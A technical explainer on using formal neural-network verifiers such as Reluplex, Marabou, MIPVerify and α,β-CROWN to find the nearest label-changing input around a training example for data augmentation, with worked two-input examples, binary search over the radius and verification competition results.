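# Using formal verification to find the nearest label-changing input around a training example and to augment training data with it

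## The nearest input that changes a network's prediction

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take a small grey image of a handwritten digit and return one of the ten digits. Neural networks do this well, but very close to many of their training examples there are inputs on which the prediction changes, and a person often cannot tell the two images apart. Formal verification proves properties of programs instead of testing them on samples. Researchers can use it to search the whole neighbourhood of a training example for such inputs and, with more work, to find the nearest one. Some then add these inputs to the training data, hoping the network will make fewer mistakes on new inputs.

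### Scores, distances and balls

A network takes a list of numbers, called coordinates, as input. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 coordinates, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer in between computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Most verification work assumes this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls these two states active and inactive. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear formula, which makes exact reasoning about it possible. This reasoning is difficult because n units allow up to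 2ⁿ combinations of states.

The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate, max over i of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Darkening one pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 and darkening all 784 by 0.1 therefore give the same distance. The ball of radius ε around an example contains every input within L-infinity distance ε of it. It is a cube centred on the example, cut off at the limits of valid inputs (a black pixel can only get lighter). Brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, so a ball of radius 8/255 contains every image made by changing each pixel by up to eight levels, independently of the others. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that this shape suits verifiers, because membership can be written as linear constraints, two per coordinate. Checking the images one at a time is infeasible, because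 even a ball of radius 1/255 can contain 3⁷⁸⁴ of them, roughly 10³⁷⁴.

Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a single weighted sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the sum has n weights of average magnitude m, and every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. With 784 coordinates, m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it grows by 3.92, whereas changing one coordinate by 0.01 would typically move it by 0.005. They also changed a prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by perturbing each coordinate by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent.

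### The problem stated formally

Call the training example around which the search runs the root, and write x₀ for it, y₀ for its label and f(x) for the class that the network predicts at x. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, a paper about predicting what a person working next to a robot means to do, pose the search as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ over x′

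subject to ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x₀), and x′ ∈ X

Here X is the set of valid inputs. The first constraint keeps x′ in the ball, so the problem has no solution if no input in the ball changes the prediction. Without that constraint, the optimum is the minimum distortion, ε*, which depends on both the network and the root. Liu and colleagues describe the same number as the largest disturbance that leaves the prediction unchanged.

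Suppose, for example, that inputs have two coordinates between 0 and 1, class A scores x₁ + x₂, and class B always scores 1. The root (0.7, 0.6) has label A, and the network correctly predicts A, with a score of 1.3 against 1. To lower A's score to 1, the sum of the coordinates must fall by 0.3. The smallest such change under the L-infinity distance lowers both coordinates by 0.15, which gives (0.55, 0.45), so ε* = 0.15. A search with ε = 0.1 therefore finds no such input, while one with ε = 0.2 succeeds. The two classes tie at (0.55, 0.45), and B wins only slightly beyond that point, but the difference is within a solver's numerical tolerance.

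### Two readings of a changed prediction

Liu and Liu write the condition for a change in two ways. The search problem above requires f(x′) ≠ f(x₀), so the prediction must differ from the one at the root. Earlier in the paper, their statement of the whole training problem requires f(x′) ≠ y₀, so the prediction must differ from the root's label. The two conditions are the same when the network classifies the root correctly, because then f(x₀) = y₀.

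The two versions give different answers when the network misclassifies the root. Take the root (0.5, 0.4) in the toy case, again with label A. Its scores are 0.9 for A and 1 for B, so the network predicts B. Under the label version, the root already meets every constraint, so the answer is x′ = x₀ at distance 0. Under the prediction version, the search has to find an input where the network no longer predicts B. The nearest one is (0.55, 0.45), reached by raising both coordinates by 0.05, where the network starts to predict A, the root's label. With two classes, the prediction version always takes a misclassified root to an input where the network agrees with the root's label. With more classes, the search may end in a third class instead.

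When the network misclassifies a root, the label version returns an example that is already in the training set, while the prediction version returns a new point that may need little correction. Liu and Liu's pseudocode does not make clear which version they ran. It passes the label to the search routine, which only the label version needs, but a comment beside that line refers to the prediction version. The choice probably matters most early in training. On one of their two tasks, which has two classes, their network had 51.33% accuracy on held-out data after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), so it may well have misclassified many roots at that stage too.

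Other papers also use one version or the other. The label version appears in the survey by Liu and colleagues and in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). Katz and colleagues compare two predictions, as does *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016). *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025) also searches for a change from the model's current prediction, even though it runs the verifier on examples that have just been labeled. Only the prediction version can be used before an example has a label.

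A label-changing input is an input in the ball whose predicted class differs from the root's label, and ε* is the distance from the root to the nearest one. A misclassified root is itself label-changing, so it has ε* = 0.

### What the nearest input offers a training set

Liu and Liu want these inputs because they consider them the most "confusing" ones for the network. For a correctly classified root, the nearest label-changing input lies on the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie and the prediction flips. Training on that input with its label teaches the network which side of the boundary it belongs on, whereas training on an input deep inside a region that the network already classifies correctly changes little. Liu and Liu call the found input a true adversary if its real class matches the root's and a false adversary if it doesn't. They think both kinds are useful, provided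 the label is right.

If a small change to the root flips the prediction, the network is weak there, so ε* ranks training examples by how much the regions around them need attention. IADA (iterative adversarial data augmentation), Liu and Liu's training method, uses this ranking to decide where to search next. Spiegelman and colleagues describe a related practice in active learning, which tries to spend a limited labelling budget on the most informative examples. Some active learning methods estimate how far each unlabelled input is from the decision boundary and send the closest ones to a human for labelling. The ranking depends on the choice of distance, however, and researchers have largely agreed on the L-infinity distance between images for convenience, not because it is an established measure of perceived similarity.

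Training on random points from the ball requires no search, but an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that it works less well than training on inputs found by search, at least for resistance to small perturbations. They trained MNIST networks with random noise of size up to 0.25 on each pixel, and these networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the inputs that a deliberate search produced at the same radius. A network trained on such inputs misclassified 17.9%. In a random perturbation, the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out in each weighted sum. The search did not produce the nearest label-changing inputs, however, so the result supports searching in general but leaves open whether the nearest input is the best one to search for.

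### Gradient attacks and verifiers

A gradient attack is the fast way to search. The gradient of the network's loss (its training error on one example) with respect to the input gives, for each coordinate, the direction of change that increases the error. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes the three best-known attacks. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step, to x₀ + ε · sign(gradient), and clips the result to valid pixel values. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the input back into the ball. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the distance to the root plus a penalty that vanishes once the desired class has the highest score. All three follow the local slope, so they can stop at a point that is better only than those near it, and a failed attack does not prove that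 no label-changing input exists. For one MNIST network and a ball of radius 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD produced a misclassified input for 39.22% of test images, while their exhaustive method established that such inputs exist for 48.98%.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property over a whole region of inputs. Liu and colleagues describe the general task as checking that if the input lies in a set 𝒳, then the output lies in a set 𝒴. Here 𝒳 is the ball and 𝒴 is the set of outputs in which the root's label has the highest score. If the statement is false, the verifier can return a counterexample, which is a label-changing input in the ball. Some verifiers may also return "unknown". A single query checks only whether the ball contains a label-changing input. Finding the nearest one takes repeated queries with different radii, or a solver that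 minimises the distance directly.

How far one can trust a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. It is sound if it never declares a ball free of label changes when the ball contains one. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Definitions vary between papers. Liu and colleagues include in completeness the requirement that every reported violation be real, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes it in soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it recognises every true property as true, and adds that some solvers rely on heuristics that may break soundness.

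The two properties are not equally important for collecting training data. A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to notice, and it leads to a missed training input, or to an ε* that is too large because the verifier missed a nearer label-changing input. An incomplete verifier merely fails to return an input or a proof for some roots, and those roots contribute nothing. Tjeng and colleagues note that the same happens with a complete verifier under a time limit.

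### From adversarial examples to training data

This line of work began in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the name "adversarial examples" for imperceptibly altered images that a network misclassifies. They posed the problem of finding the closest such image, using Euclidean distance and a chosen target class, but could solve it only approximately. They also trained on these examples and brought one small MNIST network below 1.2% test error, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights, though the gain appeared only when they perturbed the network's inner layers as well as its input. In 2016 Huang and colleagues searched a region exhaustively by reducing it to a finite grid of points. In 2017 Reluplex removed the need for a grid in ReLU networks, and later that year Carlini and colleagues used it to construct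 examples with a proof that, up to a small tolerance, no nearer one exists. IADA brought verification into the training loop in 2021, with people labelling some of the inputs it found. In December 2025 Spiegelman and colleagues reported adding several verifier-generated inputs for each newly labelled example, drawn from anywhere in the ball around that example rather than specifically the nearest. They believe theirs is the first work to bring such inputs into active learning. That holds for the usual setting, in which a method picks examples from a pool of unlabelled data, but Liu and Liu had already remarked that IADA, which generates its own inputs and asks an expert about them, can count as active learning.

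## How a verifier searches a ball of fixed radius

Each query to a verifier covers one network, one root and one radius ε. To check whether the ball contains a label-changing input, the verifier sets up a constraint problem, a list of equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the input's coordinates and the values of the network's units. Any solution gives the coordinates of a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the ball contains no label-changing input. Solvers differ mainly in how they treat the ReLUs, the only nonlinear part of the problem.

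### One query per rival class

Let y be the root's label and sₖ(x) the score of class k at input x. The prediction changes when the margin mⱼ(x) = s_y(x) − sⱼ(x) is zero or negative for some rival class j, counting a tie as a change. For each rival class, the verifier searches the ball for an input x with mⱼ(x) ≤ 0, which makes nine queries per root for MNIST. A solution to any query is a label-changing input, and a proof that the ball contains none must rule out a solution to every query. Equivalently, the solver can minimise mⱼ over the ball and check whether the minimum is positive.

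VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, uses this form. Each problem file describes the counterexamples as a disjunction over the other classes that the network might predict, so an "unsatisfiable" result means that the tool has proved the property (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Tjeng and colleagues instead put all rivals into one problem by encoding the maximum of their scores. Before solving, their verifier, MIPVerify, discards every rival whose highest possible score in the ball is below the lowest possible score of some other class. On one MNIST network with a radius of 0.1, this removed an average of 6.57 rivals per image.

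### A network with two inputs

One small network can serve for every method in this section. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

Class A always scores 0.3, and class B scores h₁ + h₂. The root is (0.5, 0.5) with label A. Both weighted sums are 0 there, so B scores 0 and the network correctly predicts A. B is the only rival class, so there is one query, and its margin is 0.3 − h₁ − h₂. For a radius ε up to 0.5, the ball contains every input with both coordinates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε.

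Interval arithmetic bounds the margin with the least computation, by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum z₁ ranges from −2ε, when both inputs equal 0.5 − ε, to 2ε, when both equal 0.5 + ε. The difference z₂ has the same range, with its maximum at x₁ = 0.5 + ε and x₂ = 0.5 − ε. Each ReLU outputs at most 2ε, so class B's score is at most 4ε and the margin is at least 0.3 − 4ε. This bound is positive for every radius below 0.075, which proves that those balls contain no label change. At ε = 0.12 the bound is −0.18, which doesn't show whether the ball contains a label change, because the true minimum may be well above it. The bound is loose because it combines the largest h₁, which requires a high x₂, with the largest h₂, which requires a low x₂.

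### Stable and unstable ReLUs

The ranges also show which ReLUs make the problem hard. Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU lies between l and u for every input in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. A linear equation can replace the ReLU in either case, and Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the solver has to consider both states.

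Whether a ReLU is stable depends on the root and the radius. In the example, both ReLUs receive 0 at the root, so they are unstable at every radius. In the ball of radius ε = 0.1 around (0.2, 0.3), z₁ ranges from −0.7 to −0.3, so h₁ is always 0, but z₂ ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so h₂ is unstable. A larger ball can only widen these ranges, so the number of unstable ReLUs tends to grow with ε.

Once the solver has fixed the state of each unstable ReLU, the query becomes a linear program, that is, the optimisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities, for which fast and exact methods exist. Only the unstable ReLUs add to the number of combinations, and each one can double it. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so no known method escapes this growth in every case. The example has four combinations:

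| h₁ | h₂ | Score of B | Inputs concerned | Highest score of B in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2ε, wherever x₁ = 0.5 + ε |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2ε, at (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε) |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2ε, at (0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

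Class B scores at most 2ε in the ball, and some inputs there reach that score, so the smallest margin is exactly 0.3 − 2ε. This margin falls to 0 at ε = 0.15, so the minimum distortion ε* of this root is 0.15. The nearest label-changing inputs are the points on one edge of the ball of that radius, from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.65, 0.65).

Verification time depends far more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1. The first was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss over the ball. It had about 121 unstable ReLUs per test image, and their verifier took 3.52 seconds per image on average. The second was trained on inputs found by PGD. It had about 546 unstable ReLUs per image, and the verifier took 135.74 seconds on average. Even 121 unstable ReLUs allow some 10³⁶ combinations,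 so the solver must have skipped nearly all of them. Solvers do this by proving that whole groups of combinations cannot contain a solution.

### Repairing ReLUs one at a time: Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy a set of linear equations. The method repeatedly picks a variable whose value is outside its permitted range, moves it back into range and adjusts the others so that the equations still hold. It stops when all variables are in range, or when one is out of range and no adjustment can help. The second case proves that the constraints have no solution.

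Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for its output. They also allow the pair to disagree for a while. In the example, take ε = 0.2, so that both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and look for an input on which B scores at least 0.3. A simplified run that starts from the root goes like this:

1. At the root, z₁, z₂, h₁ and h₂ are all 0, so B scores 0, which is too low.
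2. The solver raises h₁ to 0.3. B now scores 0.3 and every linear constraint holds, but h₁ = 0.3 does not match max(0, z₁) = 0.
3. To repair this pair, the solver raises z₁ to 0.3, which requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.3. It sets x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.6. This makes z₂ = 0.1 while h₂ is still 0, so the second pair is now wrong.
4. The solver sets h₂ to 0.1. Both pairs agree, B scores 0.4, and (0.7, 0.6) is a label-changing input.

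The solver did not have to decide in advance which ReLUs are active. It found a label-changing input at distance 0.2 from the root, although the nearest ones are at 0.15, because any label-changing input in the ball satisfied the query.

Repairing one pair can break another, so the repairs can cycle indefinitely. The implementation that Katz and colleagues tested therefore split on a ReLU after repairing it five times. A split creates two copies of the problem, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. This rule limits splits to the ReLUs that need repeated repair and still guarantees that the search ends.

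Much of the saving comes from tightening ranges during the search. In the earlier example with ε = 0.12, no label change exists. Both weighted sums are at most 0.24, so both ReLUs output at most 0.24. The query requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.3, so h₁ must be at least 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so h₁ = z₁, and the same argument gives h₂ = z₂. Class B then scores z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.24 and so cannot reach the required 0.3. This proves without any splits that the ball contains no label change, and the same steps work for every radius below 0.15. Interval arithmetic failed at this radius because it propagates bounds only from the input to the output, while the solver also propagates them backwards from the score that a label change would need.

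Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. For one property, proofs on 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits in total, and the deepest chain of nested splits in each network averaged 47 splits. Reluplex also traces which splits caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once and skip the cases under them.

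Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that DeepSoI has replaced the repair steps as the default procedure. DeepSoI starts from a relaxation, a simpler set of linear constraints that all true solutions and some false ones satisfy. It then adds up how far the current values violate the true ReLU equations and tries to reduce this total to 0. In the example with ε = 0.12, the relaxation in the next part of this section allows a score of 0.3 for B, but the true network reaches at most 0.24. The total violation therefore cannot fall below 0.06, and the solver has to split. Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. With ε = 0.2, the total can reach 0, and the values at that point describe a real counterexample.

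In Marabou 2.0, a split only changes the range of an existing variable instead of adding an equation as before. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the runtime of the simplex engine by more than half. Marabou also now uses propagated linear bounds, the central technique in α,β-CROWN, to recompute the ranges of all units at every new stage of the search.

### One binary variable per unstable ReLU: MIPVerify

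A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. General-purpose commercial solvers for such programs have existed for a long time, so a verifier can encode the network and leave the search to one of them. MIPVerify does this with four inequalities and one binary variable a for each unstable ReLU with input z, output h and range l ≤ z ≤ u:

h ≥ z

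h ≥ 0

h ≤ u · a

h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the third inequality gives h ≤ 0, and with the second, h = 0. The first then requires z ≤ 0, so this is the inactive state. If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z, and with the first, h = z. The second then requires z ≥ 0, so this is the active state. The encoding is therefore exact. In the example with ε = 0.12, the range is −0.24 to 0.24, so the two upper limits on h₁ are 0.24 · a₁ and z₁ + 0.24 · (1 − a₁). The whole problem consists of eight such inequalities, the limits on x₁ and x₂, and the requirement that h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.3.

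A mixed-integer solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets a take any value from 0 to 1. The third inequality then gives a ≥ h/u, and putting the smallest permitted a into the fourth gives

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

This is the straight line from the point where z = l and h = 0 to the point where z = u and h = u. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. In the example l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the line is h ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the two lines gives

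h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ − 0.5 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 3ε, which proves that the label cannot change within any radius below 0.1. This improves on interval arithmetic, which bounds z₁ and z₂ separately. Raising x₂ increases z₁ and lowers z₂ by the same amount, so x₂ cancels out in the linear formula for the margin.

At ε = 0.12 the relaxed problem still has a solution. One is x₁ = 0.62, x₂ = 0.5, h₁ = h₂ = 0.18, with both binary variables at 0.75. B appears to score 0.36, but on this input the real network gives h₁ = h₂ = 0.12 and a score of 0.24. The solver then branches on one of the variables:

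- With a₁ = 0, h₁ is 0, and B scores at most z₂/2 + 0.12, which is at most 0.24. No label change is possible here, whatever the state of h₂.
- With a₁ = 1, h₁ equals z₁, and the relaxation still allows a score of 0.36, at (0.62, 0.62). The solver branches on a₂, and in both cases the limit falls to 0.24.

The search ends after checking three of the four linear cases in the table. Skipping one case saves little work, but on a larger network, closing a branch early can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

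The ranges l and u affect the speed of the search as well as the number of binary variables. For a ReLU whose input lies between −10 and 0.1, the triangle relaxation limits h to about 0.1 at z = 0. Some earlier verifiers used symmetric ranges, here −10 to 10, which raises that limit to 5. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their asymmetric ranges with symmetric ones, the average time per image on an MNIST network rose from 3.52 seconds to 4,598 seconds. When they computed the ranges over all valid inputs instead of only over the ball, the average was about 58 seconds. To save time computing the ranges, MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and solves a linear program for a tighter range only if the interval result doesn't settle whether the ReLU is active or inactive.

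These refinements made a large difference at the time. In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries on the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three within about a second and timed out on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. With their tighter encoding, Tjeng and colleagues reported finding the minimum distortion on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. However, they took the Reluplex timings from another group's paper, so differences in hardware and set-up may explain part of the gap.

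Their best-known result concerns the MNIST network with about 121 unstable ReLUs per image. At a radius of 0.1, they found a misclassified input for 4.38% of test images and proved that none exists for the rest, which gave the first exact error rate of this kind for an MNIST classifier. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassified before any change. PGD had found misclassified inputs for 4.11%. The full test set took about 10 hours on eight processors, and the solver did not have to branch for more than half of the images.

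Tjeng and colleagues also ran MIPVerify at a radius of 8/255 on a network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It reached the time limit of 1,200 seconds on only 0.31% of the test images. This is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the network misclassified 72.93% of the images before any perturbation, and for those the verifier can answer the query at the root of its search.

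### Propagated linear bounds and branching: α,β-CROWN

A general-purpose linear-program solver is slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that make neural networks fast. The method behind α,β-CROWN replaces it with a calculation of the same type as running the network itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe it in full. It builds on an earlier method called CROWN, which replaces each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one that is never below the ReLU's output and one that is never above it:

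αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. To bound the margin from below, CROWN starts at the output and works back to the input. Where a ReLU lowers the margin, it substitutes the upper line, and where a ReLU raises the margin, it substitutes the lower one. In the example both ReLUs lower the margin, so the calculation is

0.3 − h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.3 − (z₁/2 + ε) − (z₂/2 + ε) = 0.8 − x₁ − 2ε.

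The result is a linear function of the inputs. Minimizing it over the ball takes no solver, because each coordinate can be set to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. Here x₁ = 0.5 + ε, and the bound is 0.3 − 3ε, the same as from the triangle relaxation. Wang and colleagues prove that the two bounds agree in general when the ranges of the units are fixed and the free parameters have their best values.

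One of these parameters is α, the slope of the lower line. The example does not use it, but if class B scored h₁ − h₂ instead, the margin would be 0.3 − h₁ + h₂, and h₂ would need its lower line. With α = 1 the method proves that the margin is at least 0.3 − 3ε, and with α = 0 it proves 0.3 − 2ε, which is the exact minimum. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the bound by gradient ascent on α and stop at any time. It can tighten the ranges of the units in the middle layers in the same way, and the final bound can then be tighter than that of a linear program whose ranges stay fixed.

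If the bound remains negative, the verifier splits the problem, as the other two methods do. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier bounds the margin on each subproblem, discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest further. The example at ε = 0.12 gives the same tree as before. Without a split, the bound is −0.06. With h₁ inactive it is 0.06, which closes that branch, and with h₁ active it is still −0.06. Splitting h₂ inside the active branch gives a bound of 0.06 in both cases, which closes them too.

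In this example the verifier needs only the new linear formula for each split ReLU. In general it also needs the condition that defines the branch, which plain CROWN cannot use. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this to the way such methods bound each neuron independently. The parameter β brings the condition into the bound. For example, in the branch where h₁ is inactive, x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0. If the score of B there were 2x₁ + x₂, as it might be in a larger network, its maximum over the whole ball would be 1.5 + 3ε, reached only at the corner (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε), which is outside the branch. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the score, for some β ≥ 0, gives an expression that is at least as large as the score inside the branch, because the subtracted term is never positive there. The maximum of this expression over the ball is therefore still an upper bound on the score in the branch. With β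 = 1 the expression becomes x₁ + 1, and the bound falls to 1.5 + ε, which is exact.

As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, and the verifier optimizes β by gradient ascent. The verifier can also use β to detect branches that contain no inputs because their splits contradict each other. In such a branch, the bound improves without limit as β grows. Without β, branch and bound with CROWN can keep working on empty branches, and it is complete only if a slower solver checks them. Wang and colleagues prove that with β the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, assuming exact arithmetic.

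The speedup comes from solving each subproblem faster. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older branch-and-bound verifier that solves a linear program in each branch, using the same rule to choose which ReLU to split. The older verifier explored about 1,000 branches per query and took 2,368 seconds on average, or over two seconds per branch. β-CROWN explored about 510,000 and took 226 seconds, or less than a thousandth of a second per branch. It also reduced the share of queries that reached the one-hour limit from 36% to 6%. A better splitting rule, which computes bounds for a few promising ReLUs before choosing one, reduced β-CROWN's average time to 118 seconds and its timeouts to 3%.

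Bounds can prove that the ball contains no label change, but to find a counterexample the verifier also has to run the network on actual inputs. A natural input to try is a point where the linear bound is lowest. In the example with ε = 0.2, the minimum lies at x₁ = 0.7 with any x₂, and running the network on (0.7, 0.5) gives B a score of 0.4, which changes the label. Many tools also try a gradient attack before they start on a proof. In the example, the attack needs a random starting point because common software sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so the gradient at the root gives no direction to move in.

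Branch and bound can also divide the ball itself. With ε = 0.12, a verifier can cut the range of x₂ into five equal slices, each 0.048 wide. Within a slice, interval arithmetic limits the score of B to 0.24 + 0.048 = 0.288, which is below 0.3, so five simple calculations verify the whole ball. Four slices would not be enough, because the limit would then be exactly 0.3. Dividing the ball works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so for images verifiers mostly split on ReLUs. By default, Marabou's parallel mode divides the inputs only when there are ten or fewer.

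### Which designs lead in 2025 and 2026

The leading verifiers now use branch and bound with bounds propagated on GPUs. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools in 2026 were also of this type. Marabou still came third in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), but it appears in neither of the later rankings.

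Newer tools still use the older ideas. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight ranges with its own bounds, then passes the query to a mixed-integer solver. It also uses cutting planes from integer programming, which are extra inequalities that remove false solutions of the relaxation without removing any true ones. In 2025 its developers added a technique called Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a subproblem already proved safe and tightens the ranges in what remains.

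NeuralSAT, which placed second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, uses Reluplex's logic-solver architecture and learns from contradictions, but it does its arithmetic with propagated bounds. PyRAT, third in both years, represents the possible values of the units with zonotopes, which are sets that record how several values vary together. It splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for large ones. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, combines most of these techniques, including mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes for the linear bounds. Its developers built it in about two months with an AI coding assistant.

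The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN with and without optimised slopes, but never splits. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, settled 3,164. Splitting does not account for the whole gap, because the two tools differ in other ways as well.

Recent research focuses on making the search tree smaller or faster to explore. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the tree as growing exponentially, with bounds tightened after each split to slow the growth. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) observes that existing tools compute a bound at every node along a path until a proof succeeds. Its method uses less computation to find the node where the proof succeeds, and cut average verification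 time by 17% to 30% on five networks. These improvements keep the same basic method, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes as the basis of most modern verifiers.

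## From a fixed radius to the nearest label-changing input

A counterexample from a ball of fixed radius shows only that ε* is no larger than that input's distance from the root. On the two-input network of the previous section, the search of the ball of radius 0.2 returned a counterexample at distance 0.2, although ε* is 0.15. To get the nearest input, one can either repeat the query at different radii or have the solver minimise the distance instead.

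### Binary search over the radius

Balls around the same root are nested, so a label-changing input in one ball is also in every larger ball, and a proof that one ball contains none covers every smaller ball. The answer to a query therefore changes only once as the radius grows, at ε*, and binary search can locate that point. The search keeps a lower limit, the largest radius proved free of label changes, and an upper limit, the distance to the nearest label-changing input found so far. Each step queries the radius halfway between the two limits and updates one of them.

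Suppose a gradient attack on the two-input network has found a label-changing input at distance 0.22. The lower limit starts at 0, and the search goes like this:

| Query | Radius | Label-changing input? | Limits on ε* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | none | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.165 | found | 0.11 to 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.1375 | none | 0.1375 to 0.165 |
| 4 | 0.15125 | found | 0.1375 to 0.15125 |
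| 5 | 0.14438 | none | 0.14438 to 0.15125 |
| 6 | 0.14781 | none | 0.14781 to 0.15125 |
| 7 | 0.14953 | none | 0.14953 to 0.15125 |
| 8 | 0.15039 | found | 0.14953 to 0.15039 |

After eight queries the limits are 0.00086 apart and enclose the true value of 0.15. In general, reaching a tolerance t from a starting interval of width w takes log₂(w/t) queries, rounded up. The search can sometimes go faster by using the counterexample's distance as the new upper limit. If the second query had returned (0.66, 0.5), the upper limit would have become 0.16 instead of 0.165.

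A better starting input that halves the starting interval saves only one query, but queries differ greatly in running time, and the slow ones tend to be close to ε*. Below ε*, the smallest margin in the ball shrinks towards 0 as the radius grows, so the verifier must compute ever tighter bounds. In the example, linear bounds alone suffice only below a radius of 0.1. Just above ε*, label-changing inputs are rare, making up only 0.4% of the ball of radius 0.15125, compared with about 18% at radius 0.22.

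Gradient attacks also fail more often when the radius is just above ε*. Tjeng and colleagues grouped MNIST test images by their exact minimum distortion and ran PGD once per image from a random starting point. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached the radius of the ball. They point out that a network could therefore appear robust to PGD while remaining vulnerable if training pushed the minimum distortion of many images to just below that radius.

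### Where the starting input comes from

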